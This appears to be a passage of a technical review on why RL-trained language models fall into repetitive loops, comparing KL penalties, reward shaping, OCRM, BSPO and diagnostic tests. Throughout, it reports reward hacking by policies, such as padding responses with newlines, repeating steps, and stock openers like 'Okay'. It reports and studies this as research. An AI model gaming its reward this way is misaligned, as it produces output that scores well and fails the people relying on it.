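*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studies a reward formula that is itself at fault. It rewards models for being certain of their own outputs, which encourages collapse whatever the training data contain. For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, a KL penalty with β = 0.005 slowed the shortening of responses and preserved some entropy, but only delayed the collapse. The collapse produced short responses rather than loops, so the study bears only on what the penalty can do in general.

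A KL penalty's failure to stop repetition is about as ambiguous as its success. Pang and colleagues' translation runs became repetitive even with a large β, yet they are the best case for extrapolation in a real task.

### Quality against distance

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of how quality changes with distance from the reference model. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of responses in place of human annotators. Gao et al. trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs, kept the rest for testing, and optimised policies against the proxies.

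The proxy score rose and kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

R = d(a − b log d) for PPO, and R = d(a − b d) for best-of-n,

where best-of-n means sampling n responses and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest. The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The PPO curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1, so a smaller b lets the policy travel further before quality falls, and b shrank as the proxy grew.

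They expect that most of the fall comes from text outside the proxy's training distribution. Their example is again a learned preference for length that persists where longer answers are no longer better. This is the extrapolation explanation applied to quality in general, but the shape of the curve doesn't establish it. Rafailov and colleagues found that the same formula also fits DPO, which trains no separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic fit.

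In runs with different KL penalty weights (β), the gold score was the same at any given distance from the starting policy. A larger β only made the run settle earlier on the same curve, so it affected quality much as stopping training early would. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between measured and real quality. The remaining experiments therefore used no KL penalty, though the paper warns that the finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

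If a larger β acts like early stopping, the disappearance of loops shows little more than that the policy did not loop earlier in the run. Any cause that builds up over training would produce the same result. A fairer comparison would match runs by KL distance instead of number of steps. If loops begin at the same distance whatever the value of β, the penalty has only slowed the policy's movement toward that distance.

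Later work also found that the KL coefficient β can matter surprisingly little. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a 14-billion-parameter judge with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every setting.

KL distance is also a poor measure of how much optimisation has happened. Picking the best of 60,000 responses gives a distance of only about 10 nats, and PPO needs a much larger distance for the same gain. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that a small, well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. Making an already likely loop slightly more likely may well be such a change.

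How large should the budget be? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate it to the amount of preference data. They model true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The part with K comes from a short argument. For any positive t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2, and the best choice of t turns this into σ√(2K). The part with M holds because a policy can only choose well among responses that some comparison has touched.

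Letting the policy move more than roughly log(pM) nats from the reference model brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the logarithm in the bound is 13.3, which by coincidence is about the number of nats needed to enter the loop in the constructed example. Doubling the data adds only 0.7.

Their experiments fit the theory well. As the number of comparisons grew from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gold score for the smallest proxy followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.992, though log M fit almost as well, at 0.990. But the experiments selected only from responses already sampled from the reference model, 8,192 for each of 128 prompts, or about a million. A loop with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each response would have turned up about once. The law therefore describes ordinary reward errors on fairly ordinary text, and a trained policy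 can produce text unlike any in those samples.

### When a small distance is enough

People usually hope that a policy kept close to the reference model by a KL penalty can't do much harm. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this holds depends on the tail of the reward, meaning how fast extreme scores become rare. A reward is heavy-tailed if F(t), the share of responses scoring above t, shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at).

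The core of the proof is a simple construction. Let the average reward under the reference model be zero, and pick a constant c. Build a policy that produces responses scoring above t in a fraction c/t of cases, and otherwise behaves as the reference model does. Its average reward is at least about (c/t) × t = c. Its KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) × log(1/F(t)).

For a heavy-tailed reward, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. Since c can be any number, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model. If true quality is light-tailed, these policies are hardly any better than the reference model, because they differ from it in only a tiny fraction of responses. Kwa et al. call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure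 once it becomes a target.

When c = 10, the policy gains about 10 points or more. If F(t) = t^(−3), which is heavy-tailed, the divergence is about 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000. If F(t) = e^(−t), the divergence stays near 10 nats at both values of t.

The penalty is much more useful when the error in the reward is light-tailed. If that error is also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's quality grows without bound as β shrinks. Independence is a strong assumption. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that it probably fails in practice, and that this failure explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw quality fall.

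Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models. On 16,000 responses written by a chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. They then searched directly for high-scoring strings. Using the best of these in 1 per cent of responses would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats but raise the average reward by only less than 0.03.

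That string added so much KL divergence because its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. The loop in the constructed example adds 23 nats even when the policy produces it every time. So a KL penalty that works very well against gibberish may do little against loops, and evidence about one doesn't apply to the other.

Loops could also produce something close to a heavy tail without an extrapolating reward model. Suppose that a formula gives a reward of 0.13 for each repeated step, as for the fillers in Gao, Xu and colleagues' experiment, and that the reference model's chance of leaving a loop after the n-th copy is 2/n. (The 2/n is invented, but self-reinforcement does make leaving less likely as a loop goes on.) The chance of reaching n copies then shrinks only as 1/n², while the reward grows in proportion to n. Going from 10 copies to 1,000 adds at most 9.3 nats of KL divergence,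 a penalty of 0.47 reward units at β = 0.05, and raises the reward by 129. Going on to 10,000 copies adds another 4.6 nats and raises the reward by another 1,170.

A length limit caps the reward, so the tail is not strictly heavy, but the penalty would be nearly useless well before the limit. The problem here comes from the summed reward and the language model. A loop that persists under a reasonable KL penalty is therefore a reason to check whether the reward grows with every copy.

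One remedy is to bound the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses the Bradley-Terry probability that the response beats a reference response, which lies between 0 and 1. If a good answer already scores 0.8, a loop can score at most 0.2 higher, which at β = 0.05 offsets the KL penalty on only 4 nats.

### Charging for the ratio

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) argues that KL divergence is the wrong measure to penalise, because its logarithm penalises too weakly the responses that the reference model hardly ever produces. The paper adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) itself. If a response's probability rises from one in a million to one in two, the ratio is 500,000 but its logarithm is only 13.1.

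Under a KL penalty alone, the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by up to about e^(R/β), where R is the range of the rewards. Adding the chi-squared penalty lowers that limit to about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limits are 485 million and 21, ignoring constants. A loop that started with a probability of one in a million could dominate the policy under the KL penalty alone, but could reach only about one in 50,000 with the chi-squared penalty added.

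Chi-squared is a suitable penalty because it is the quantity in Tang and colleagues' coverage coefficient, so the penalty grows roughly in proportion to how poorly the data cover a response.

Their example has four possible responses and n comparisons. The reference model produces a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. It produces each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The fourth response is common and worth 0. There is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in any comparison, in which case the data can't show which is better. Suppose the reward model swaps their values. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the KL-penalised optimum gives the worthless rare response a probability of about 96 per cent. With the chi-squared penalty and the same reward model, that response gets about half a per cent, and the safe response gets nearly all the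 rest.

This is a small example of what the extrapolation explanation describes, and it happens despite the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues show that a larger β does not solve the problem, because a penalty strong enough to exclude the bad response also stops the policy from learning what the data support.

Their practical method changes one line of DPO. They tested it on summarising forum posts with a 1-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4o as the judge. At β = 0.05, the two methods were about equal after one pass through the data, with win rates of 56.5 per cent for theirs and 55.8 for DPO. After four passes, theirs fell to 48.0 and DPO to 38.0. At β = 0.005, DPO fell to 14.7 per cent after one pass and 0.5 after four, while the new method stayed above 50. The new method degraded much less with more training or a smaller β, but it scarcely improved on a well-tuned DPO run.

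For long responses, the ratio can be much larger for a coherent answer than for a loop. In the constructed example, it is e^100 for the coherent 1,000-token answer and e^23 for the loop. A chi-squared penalty on whole responses would therefore rule out the coherent answer long before it ruled out the loop. This problem is easy to miss with summaries because they are short, but not with longer responses such as reasoning traces.

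### Recipes of 2025 and 2026

Many recent recipes for training reasoning models omit the KL penalty. Li and colleagues explain that developers want long reasoning to emerge, which takes the policy far from where it started. The penalty hinders this because, as the constructed example shows, it is largest for a long, coherent, changed answer.

If moving away from the reference model were enough to cause loops, these recipes should routinely produce them. Some do, including Li and colleagues' own, but others, such as Luo and colleagues' 5,000-step comparison run, don't seem to collapse.

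*APO* (2025) reports a trade-off in a model that reasons about images. Without the KL penalty, the model learned faster and scored higher on a mathematics benchmark for most of the run, then began to decline. With the penalty, it improved slowly and steadily and kept more of its general abilities. Liu, Wang and colleagues tried to get both benefits by penalizing low-entropy tokens, which mostly carry facts, more heavily than the uncertain tokens where reasoning branches. A loop consists of low-entropy tokens, so it receives the heavier penalty, but when the trained and reference models differ by 0.009 nats per token, the penalty is small even with ten times the weight.

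*Scaling Up RL* keeps the penalty and periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, because otherwise the KL term comes to dominate and the updates shrink. After a reset, the penalty no longer counts the changes the policy had already made. If the policy loops in 1 per cent of responses at the reset, entering a loop afterwards adds 4.6 nats to the KL term instead of 13.8.

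*ARMOR* (2026) took a policy at its best, just before over-optimisation set in, and resumed training with penalties of different strengths. None gave both stability and further improvement. Weak penalties did not stop the decline, and the strongest, with β = 1, kept the policy from improving. The paper points out that the usual penalty barely rises when the policy abandons good ways of reasoning. This follows from the definition of the divergence, which averages over the policy's own responses. A policy that drops half of what the reference model would write, and keeps the rest in proportion, has a divergence of only log 2, or 0.69 nats, so the penalty gives variety some protection, but not much.

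*Kevin* (2025) is the most telling case for loops. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write fast code for graphics processors, with a reward that came from running the code rather than from a learned reward model. Longer training often led to repetitive and nonsensical output, first in the last turn of an exchange and then in earlier turns. A warning sign appeared about 15 training steps before, when the model began opening its reasoning with variants such as "Okay Amigos" instead of "Okay,".

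In a run with no reward model to extrapolate, adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 and then 0.01 slowed learning without improving stability. Two changes to the optimiser, one to how the loss accounts for response length and the other a much tighter limit on the size of each update, delayed the bad output until step 100. These changes were made together, so it is unclear which one mattered, and a larger β might have worked better.

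The effect of a KL penalty can also depend on how it is implemented. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) finds that the formula used to estimate the divergence, the coefficient, and whether the penalty is added to the reward or to the loss can all significantly affect stability. A team that reports whether the penalty stopped its loops should report these details too.

### Separating the two distances

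A better experiment would compare a penalty on distance from the reference model with a penalty on distance from the reward model's data. Huang and colleagues assume that the reference model wrote all the responses in the comparisons, so the two distances coincide in their theory. Real preference data often include responses from other models, and a good one can be far from the reference model but well inside the data. An established loop is close to the reference model at every token but unlike anything that annotators saw.

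The data penalty needs to be based on the whole response, since a token-by-token test such as Dai and colleagues' could classify a loop as familiar. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) penalises a response if the preference data contain little like it, as measured by the reward model's internal representation from the layer just before the score. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also uses the reward model's internal representations, but it measures distance from the pre-RL model's responses, so its penalty is closer to a KL penalty.

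Both runs would start from the same policy, shortly before loops appear, and use the same reward model and optimiser, with penalties tuned to give similar entropy. If the data penalty stopped the loops while letting the policy move far from the reference model, and the KL penalty stopped them only by keeping the policy from moving much, that would be much better evidence for extrapolation than any sweep over β. If the KL penalty did as well or better while the policy's text stayed equally far from the data, the optimiser or the reward formula would be the more likely cause.

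A penalty on unfamiliar text also penalizes loops, so it might suppress them whatever their cause, just as a plain repetition penalty would. A further run could avoid this by making unfamiliar text neutral instead of penalizing it. Whenever a response fell too far from the data, the software would replace its score with the average for that prompt, giving it an advantage of about zero. If loops then stopped spreading, inflated scores had been driving them. If they spread anyway, something else was driving them, even if a reward model trained on loops could have suppressed them.

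## Which interventions and measurements separate the causes

The four explanations predict different results when a team changes only one part of a looping run. The table gives their predictions for six tests, assuming that only one cause is at work. For the first four tests, the changed run and an unchanged copy should start from the same checkpoint, taken shortly before loops spread.

| Test | Extrapolation | Reward formula | Language model | Optimiser |
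|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the reward model on the policy's current outputs | Loops stop | Loops continue if extra text still adds reward | Loops stay near their rate before RL | Loops continue |
| Combine the rewards differently but keep the scorer | Loops continue | Loops stop | Little change | Little change |
| Replace the scorer with a rule | Loops stop | Loops stop only if the new reward pays nothing for extra text | Little change | Loops continue |
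| Add an entropy bonus | Delay at most | Delay at most | Fewer loops in sampled text | Loops stop |
| Resample the same checkpoint at other temperatures | More loops than the reference model, even at equal entropy | More loops than the reference model, even at equal entropy | As many loops as the reference model at each temperature | As many loops as the reference model at equal entropy |
| Rescore loops with people or an independent model | Reward model scores loops too high | Single scores are fair but the total is too high | Everyone scores loops low | Everyone scores loops low |

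Real runs will be harder to interpret, because a retrained reward model that gives loops very low scores could also suppress loops that the policy inherited from the language model. If the loops disappeared, that would show that better scores were enough to stop them, but not that bad scores had started them.

### Retraining on what the policy now writes

Retraining the reward model on the policy's new outputs is the most direct test of extrapolation, because it fills the gap in the training data that supposedly causes the problem. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated several rounds of retraining, with a gold reward model in place of annotators. Over-optimisation decreased as the reward models came closer to the gold one, as we would expect if extrapolation were the cause. But the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and over-optimisation never disappeared.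 What remained could have another cause, or the policy may have shifted outside the reward model's training data again after each round.

Whether retraining the reward model reduces loops depends largely on what the new labels measure. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) update the reward model at every training step. A rule picks a response with the right answer, a second language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer, and the reward model learns to score the original higher. They report less reward hacking, and better results than with a fixed reward model or a rule alone. But this retraining would probably teach the reward model little about loops. If the correct response repeats a paragraph fifty times, the rewritten one may well repeat it too, and the loss then wouldn't train the reward model to score repetition lower. Cheng and colleagues also call for retraining process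 reward models as the policy changes, but they want the labels to cover patterns such as endless repetition as well as correctness.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found that reward hacking persisted even after they retrained the reward model on the hacking behaviours they had discovered. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write counselling replies and short stories. With the reward model alone, its scores kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks fell, from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 in counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 in writing. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic".

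The paper's own method worked better, with final benchmark scores of 3.80 and 60.5. Every five steps, a language model looks for suspicious patterns in high-scoring responses and can add one to a list of penalties. A response then loses 0.5 points for each listed pattern it contains.

Retraining may have fallen short because these failures are repetition across responses. As Baldo and colleagues note, one reply that starts with "Okay" is harmless. An annotator comparing two replies to one patient has little reason to object to it, and a reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect that thousands of others start the same way. Retraining has a better chance of fixing loops within a single response, because annotators can see them.

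### Off-policy corrected reward modeling

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old ones. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM), multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss for each old comparison by a weight based on

ρ = [π_i(y_c | x) π_i(y_r | x)] / [π_1(y_c | x) π_1(y_r | x)],

where π_1 is the starting model that wrote the responses and π_i is the current policy. If both responses have become twice as probable, ρ is 4. The annotator's preference doesn't depend on which model wrote the text, so it cancels out of the ratio. With unlimited data, weighting by ρ gives the best reward model that the chosen network can provide for the current policy's text.

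With limited data, a few enormous weights can dominate the loss. The error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a maximum weight of 1,000 requires about a million times as much data for the same guarantee. The researchers therefore flatten the weights to

w = [ρ / (0.9 + 0.1ρ)]^0.001.

Each round trains the policy with PPO on 100,000 samples, computes the weights, retrains the reward model, and makes the latest policy the new anchor of the KL penalty. Most results come from three rounds. The table gives win rates against reference responses, as judged by a larger reward model.

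| Task and policy | Standard RL (%) | OCRM, three rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The gains are large for summaries and small for chat. The win rate on summaries rose from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent when GPT-4.1 nano was used for both the training labels and the final judgments. The extra computation adds only about 19 per cent to the time for the 1-billion-parameter model.

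It is less clear that the reweighting produced these gains. The flattened weight can't exceed 10^0.001, or about 1.002, however probable a pair becomes under the new policy. A pair that has become e^100 times less probable still has a weight of about 0.90. Moving the KL anchor accounted for much of the improvement in the separate ablation, and none of the ablations retrained the reward model with equal weights. Making the flattening up to thirty times weaker produced no clear trend, though every setting beat PPO.

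The same arithmetic limits how much OCRM could help with loops. If a dataset had 58 repetitive examples, as BLEURT's did, and the policy no longer produced any of the other text in it, the weights would make those 58 examples count as about 64.

Ackermann and colleagues did not measure repetition within responses, but they counted distinct meanings among 20 answers to the same prompt. The count was slightly lower with OCRM (11.31) than with PPO (11.90). The plainest loop among their printed samples, a summary containing "What do I do?" three times in a row, came from a weighted version of DPO, which trains no separate reward model. Their results support the general account of over-optimisation as a shift in the text, but not the claim that this shift causes loops.

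### Behavior-supported policy optimization

Dai and colleagues leave the reward model's data alone and try to keep the policy where those data lie. Their method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), uses the probability b(a | s) that token a follows text s in the reward model's training data. PPO normally estimates the value of a token as its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. BSPO changes this to

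Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)] if b(a | s) > 0, and Q(s, a) = Q_min otherwise,

where Q_min is the lowest value possible. In practice a network estimates b, and a token counts as unsupported if its estimated probability is below about one in ten thousand. The same network also serves as the reward model. It has two outputs, one for the score and one for the next token, and learns both from the preference data.

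Unlike a KL penalty, BSPO doesn't penalise the policy for moving towards text that is well represented in the reward model's training data. Dai and colleagues prove that, in the idealised version, each update improves the policy until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

The BSPO experiments used Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model, with reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. A gold model with 8 billion parameters labelled the training data and scored the results. At all three sizes, BSPO ended with the highest gold score, while most of the other methods, including PPO with a KL penalty and combinations of several reward models, over-optimised. BSPO also kept improving at KL distances where the runs with a KL penalty had already declined.

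In a further test, Dai and colleagues used a reward model trained on an existing preference dataset and had GPT-4o compare the policies' answers. They converted the results to Elo ratings, which rise when a policy wins against others. The starting model was rated 1178. PPO was rated 1182 at step 79 and 1164 at step 158, while BSPO rose from 1225 to 1254 between the same steps. At step 158, BSPO's answers beat the starting model's 61.5 per cent of the time, while PPO's did so 46.8 per cent of the time.

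This strongly supports extrapolation as a cause of over-optimisation, but the researchers tracked unsupported tokens and response length, not repetition. PPO's responses approached the length limit and BSPO's didn't. This could mean that BSPO prevented loops, but ordinary padding would also make PPO's responses longer.

The token test can pass an established loop as supported, and it could also miss the way into one. Suppose that a policy enters a loop through two unusual tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand in the preference data. Together they have a probability of one in a million, but each token's probability is ten times the threshold, so the test passes both. If BSPO did stop such a policy from looping, it would probably be because it had blocked even less likely text on the way into the loop.

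### Changing the formula or the scorer

Changing the reward formula has given the clearest results so far. Clip and Delta stopped a collapse without changing the process reward model, and conditional reward modeling avoided one by tying the step rewards to the final outcome. Cheng and colleagues compared two formulas with the same scorer. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average benchmark score was about 30, below the base model's 39.5. When they judged each response by its worst step, training was stable for more than 200 steps. Under summation, the policy mainly kept planning and never solved anything, so the comparison shows how much the formula matters but is weaker evidence about verbatim loops.

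A change of formula can also fail because the new formula has its own weakness. *ScalePRM* (2025) combined an average of the step scores, weighted at 40 per cent, with a verdict on the whole response. Training reward and the number of steps still rose together, perhaps because easy extra steps can raise an average. A team running this test should therefore first score a few fixed responses with and without added repetition.

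If loops persist after a rule replaces the learned reward model, that model's extrapolation can't be sustaining them. If the loops stop, the result is harder to interpret, because the replacement usually also changes the reward from a score for every step to a single score for the answer. Rules can also reward loops. In *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026), a reward for longer reasoning led some policies to pad their responses with newline characters or repeat identical steps. Sinha and colleagues had seen the newline padding in an earlier project. In both projects, they switched to partial rewards above certain lengths and gave no reward to responses with more than five newlines in a row.

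### Entropy and temperature

An entropy bonus is the least decisive of the six tests, because more random token choices break up loops whatever caused them. The measured reward can help narrow down the cause, since the loops were probably raising the reward if it drops when they disappear, and probably preventing better answers if it rises.

Resampling requires no training. A useful test is to raise the policy's sampling temperature until its entropy on loop-free text equals the reference model's, and then compare how often the two loop. This is more informative than checking whether a checkpoint loops less at a higher temperature, because any policy might do so.

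Suppose that at some point in its reasoning the reference model repeats itself with probability 0.7 and moves on with probability 0.3. If RL only sharpens the policy, with the same effect as halving the temperature, the probability of repeating rises to 0.84, and sampling at temperature 2 brings it back to 0.7. If RL also favours repetition and raises the probability to 0.99, sampling at temperature 2 lowers it only to 0.91. An excess over the reference model's probability suggests that training reinforced repetition in particular, though a small excess is weak evidence because real optimisers don't sharpen all choices equally. The excess also doesn't show whether the reward model or the formula was responsible.

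### Whether reward rises or falls as loops spread

Before starting a new run, a team can check the logs of the old one. Measured reward should rise with repetition if the reward model scores loops highly, and fall if the policy is breaking down, because loops are then replacing better answers.

In most of the published runs with a learned or badly designed reward, the reward itself seems to have favored repetition. Reward and repetition rose together under the standard process reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested, under the critic that Wang and colleagues trained, in Rita and colleagues' likelihood experiment, and on the long sentences in Pang and colleagues' translation runs. Motwani and colleagues also class the modest rise in repetition and the appearance of stray non-English tokens in their story-writing run as reward hacking. The repetition of the slot-machine agents in *RAGEN*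 looks more like a breakdown in training, because their reward collapsed after their reasoning had narrowed to stock phrases.

The collapse that Cheng and colleagues recorded shows how this test can mislead. It began when the rule that checked answers started marking some looping responses as correct. Reward still fell as loops spread, which on its own would suggest a breakdown.

Reward can cause looping that lowers average reward, because a policy may learn to loop on one problem and then do it on others. Cheng and colleagues compare each response's verifiable reward with the average for the other seven responses to the same problem. If one response loops but contains the right answer, and the other seven are wrong, the looping response has an advantage of 1, the highest possible. The update makes looping more likely on other problems too, including those where it prevents the policy from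 answering, so average reward falls.

It would be better to log the average advantage of looping responses separately for each part of the reward. In this example, the advantage from the rule would be positive when the loops began to spread. Comparing responses within each problem also helps avoid the opposite mistake of inferring a causal link because reward and looping rise together. Both can rise without one causing the other, since reward rises in most runs until something goes wrong, and responses often get longer, which gives them more chances to loop.

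Even a perfect timing test would only separate repetition that the reward encourages from repetition caused by a breakdown of the policy. It would not show why the reward favors repetition, because a reward model that overrates repetitive text and a formula that adds up accurate scores would produce the same curves.

### How far the evidence should move belief

Bayes' rule shows how much each observation is worth:

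odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if extrapolation is the cause) / (probability of the evidence if it is not).

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. All the numbers in the next table are invented, and each explanation starts with a probability of 25 per cent. The pattern in the third and fifth columns is loops together with rising measured reward and falling human ratings.

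| Main cause | Chance of loops | Chance of the full pattern | Belief after loops alone | Belief after the full pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | 0.60 | 0.45 | 29% | 47% |
| Reward formula | 0.60 | 0.40 | 29% | 42% |
| Language model | 0.50 | 0.05 | 24% | 5% |
| Optimiser | 0.40 | 0.05 | 19% | 5% |

Loops alone have a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 (0.60/0.50), so they barely raise the probability that the reward model is extrapolating. The full pattern has a likelihood ratio of 2.7 and raises that probability to 47 per cent, mostly by making the language model and the optimiser less likely explanations. It raises the probability that the reward formula is the cause by almost as much.

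Rescoring repetitive outputs, both in full and with the repetition cut short, can separate the two leading explanations. Suppose the reward model prefers the full versions and human raters prefer the short ones. If this result has a probability of 0.8 under extrapolation, 0.2 under the reward formula and 0.1 under each of the other explanations, belief in extrapolation rises to 80 per cent.

That figure is too high, because a reward model that had learned from ordinary answers to favour length would produce the same result. If a preference for length accounted for half of the 80 per cent, that would leave 40 per cent for extrapolation. Padding the short versions to the same length with fluent, varied filler would help distinguish the two explanations. If the reward model scored the filler as highly as the loops, the problem would be its preference for length, and labelling more loops might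 not fix it.
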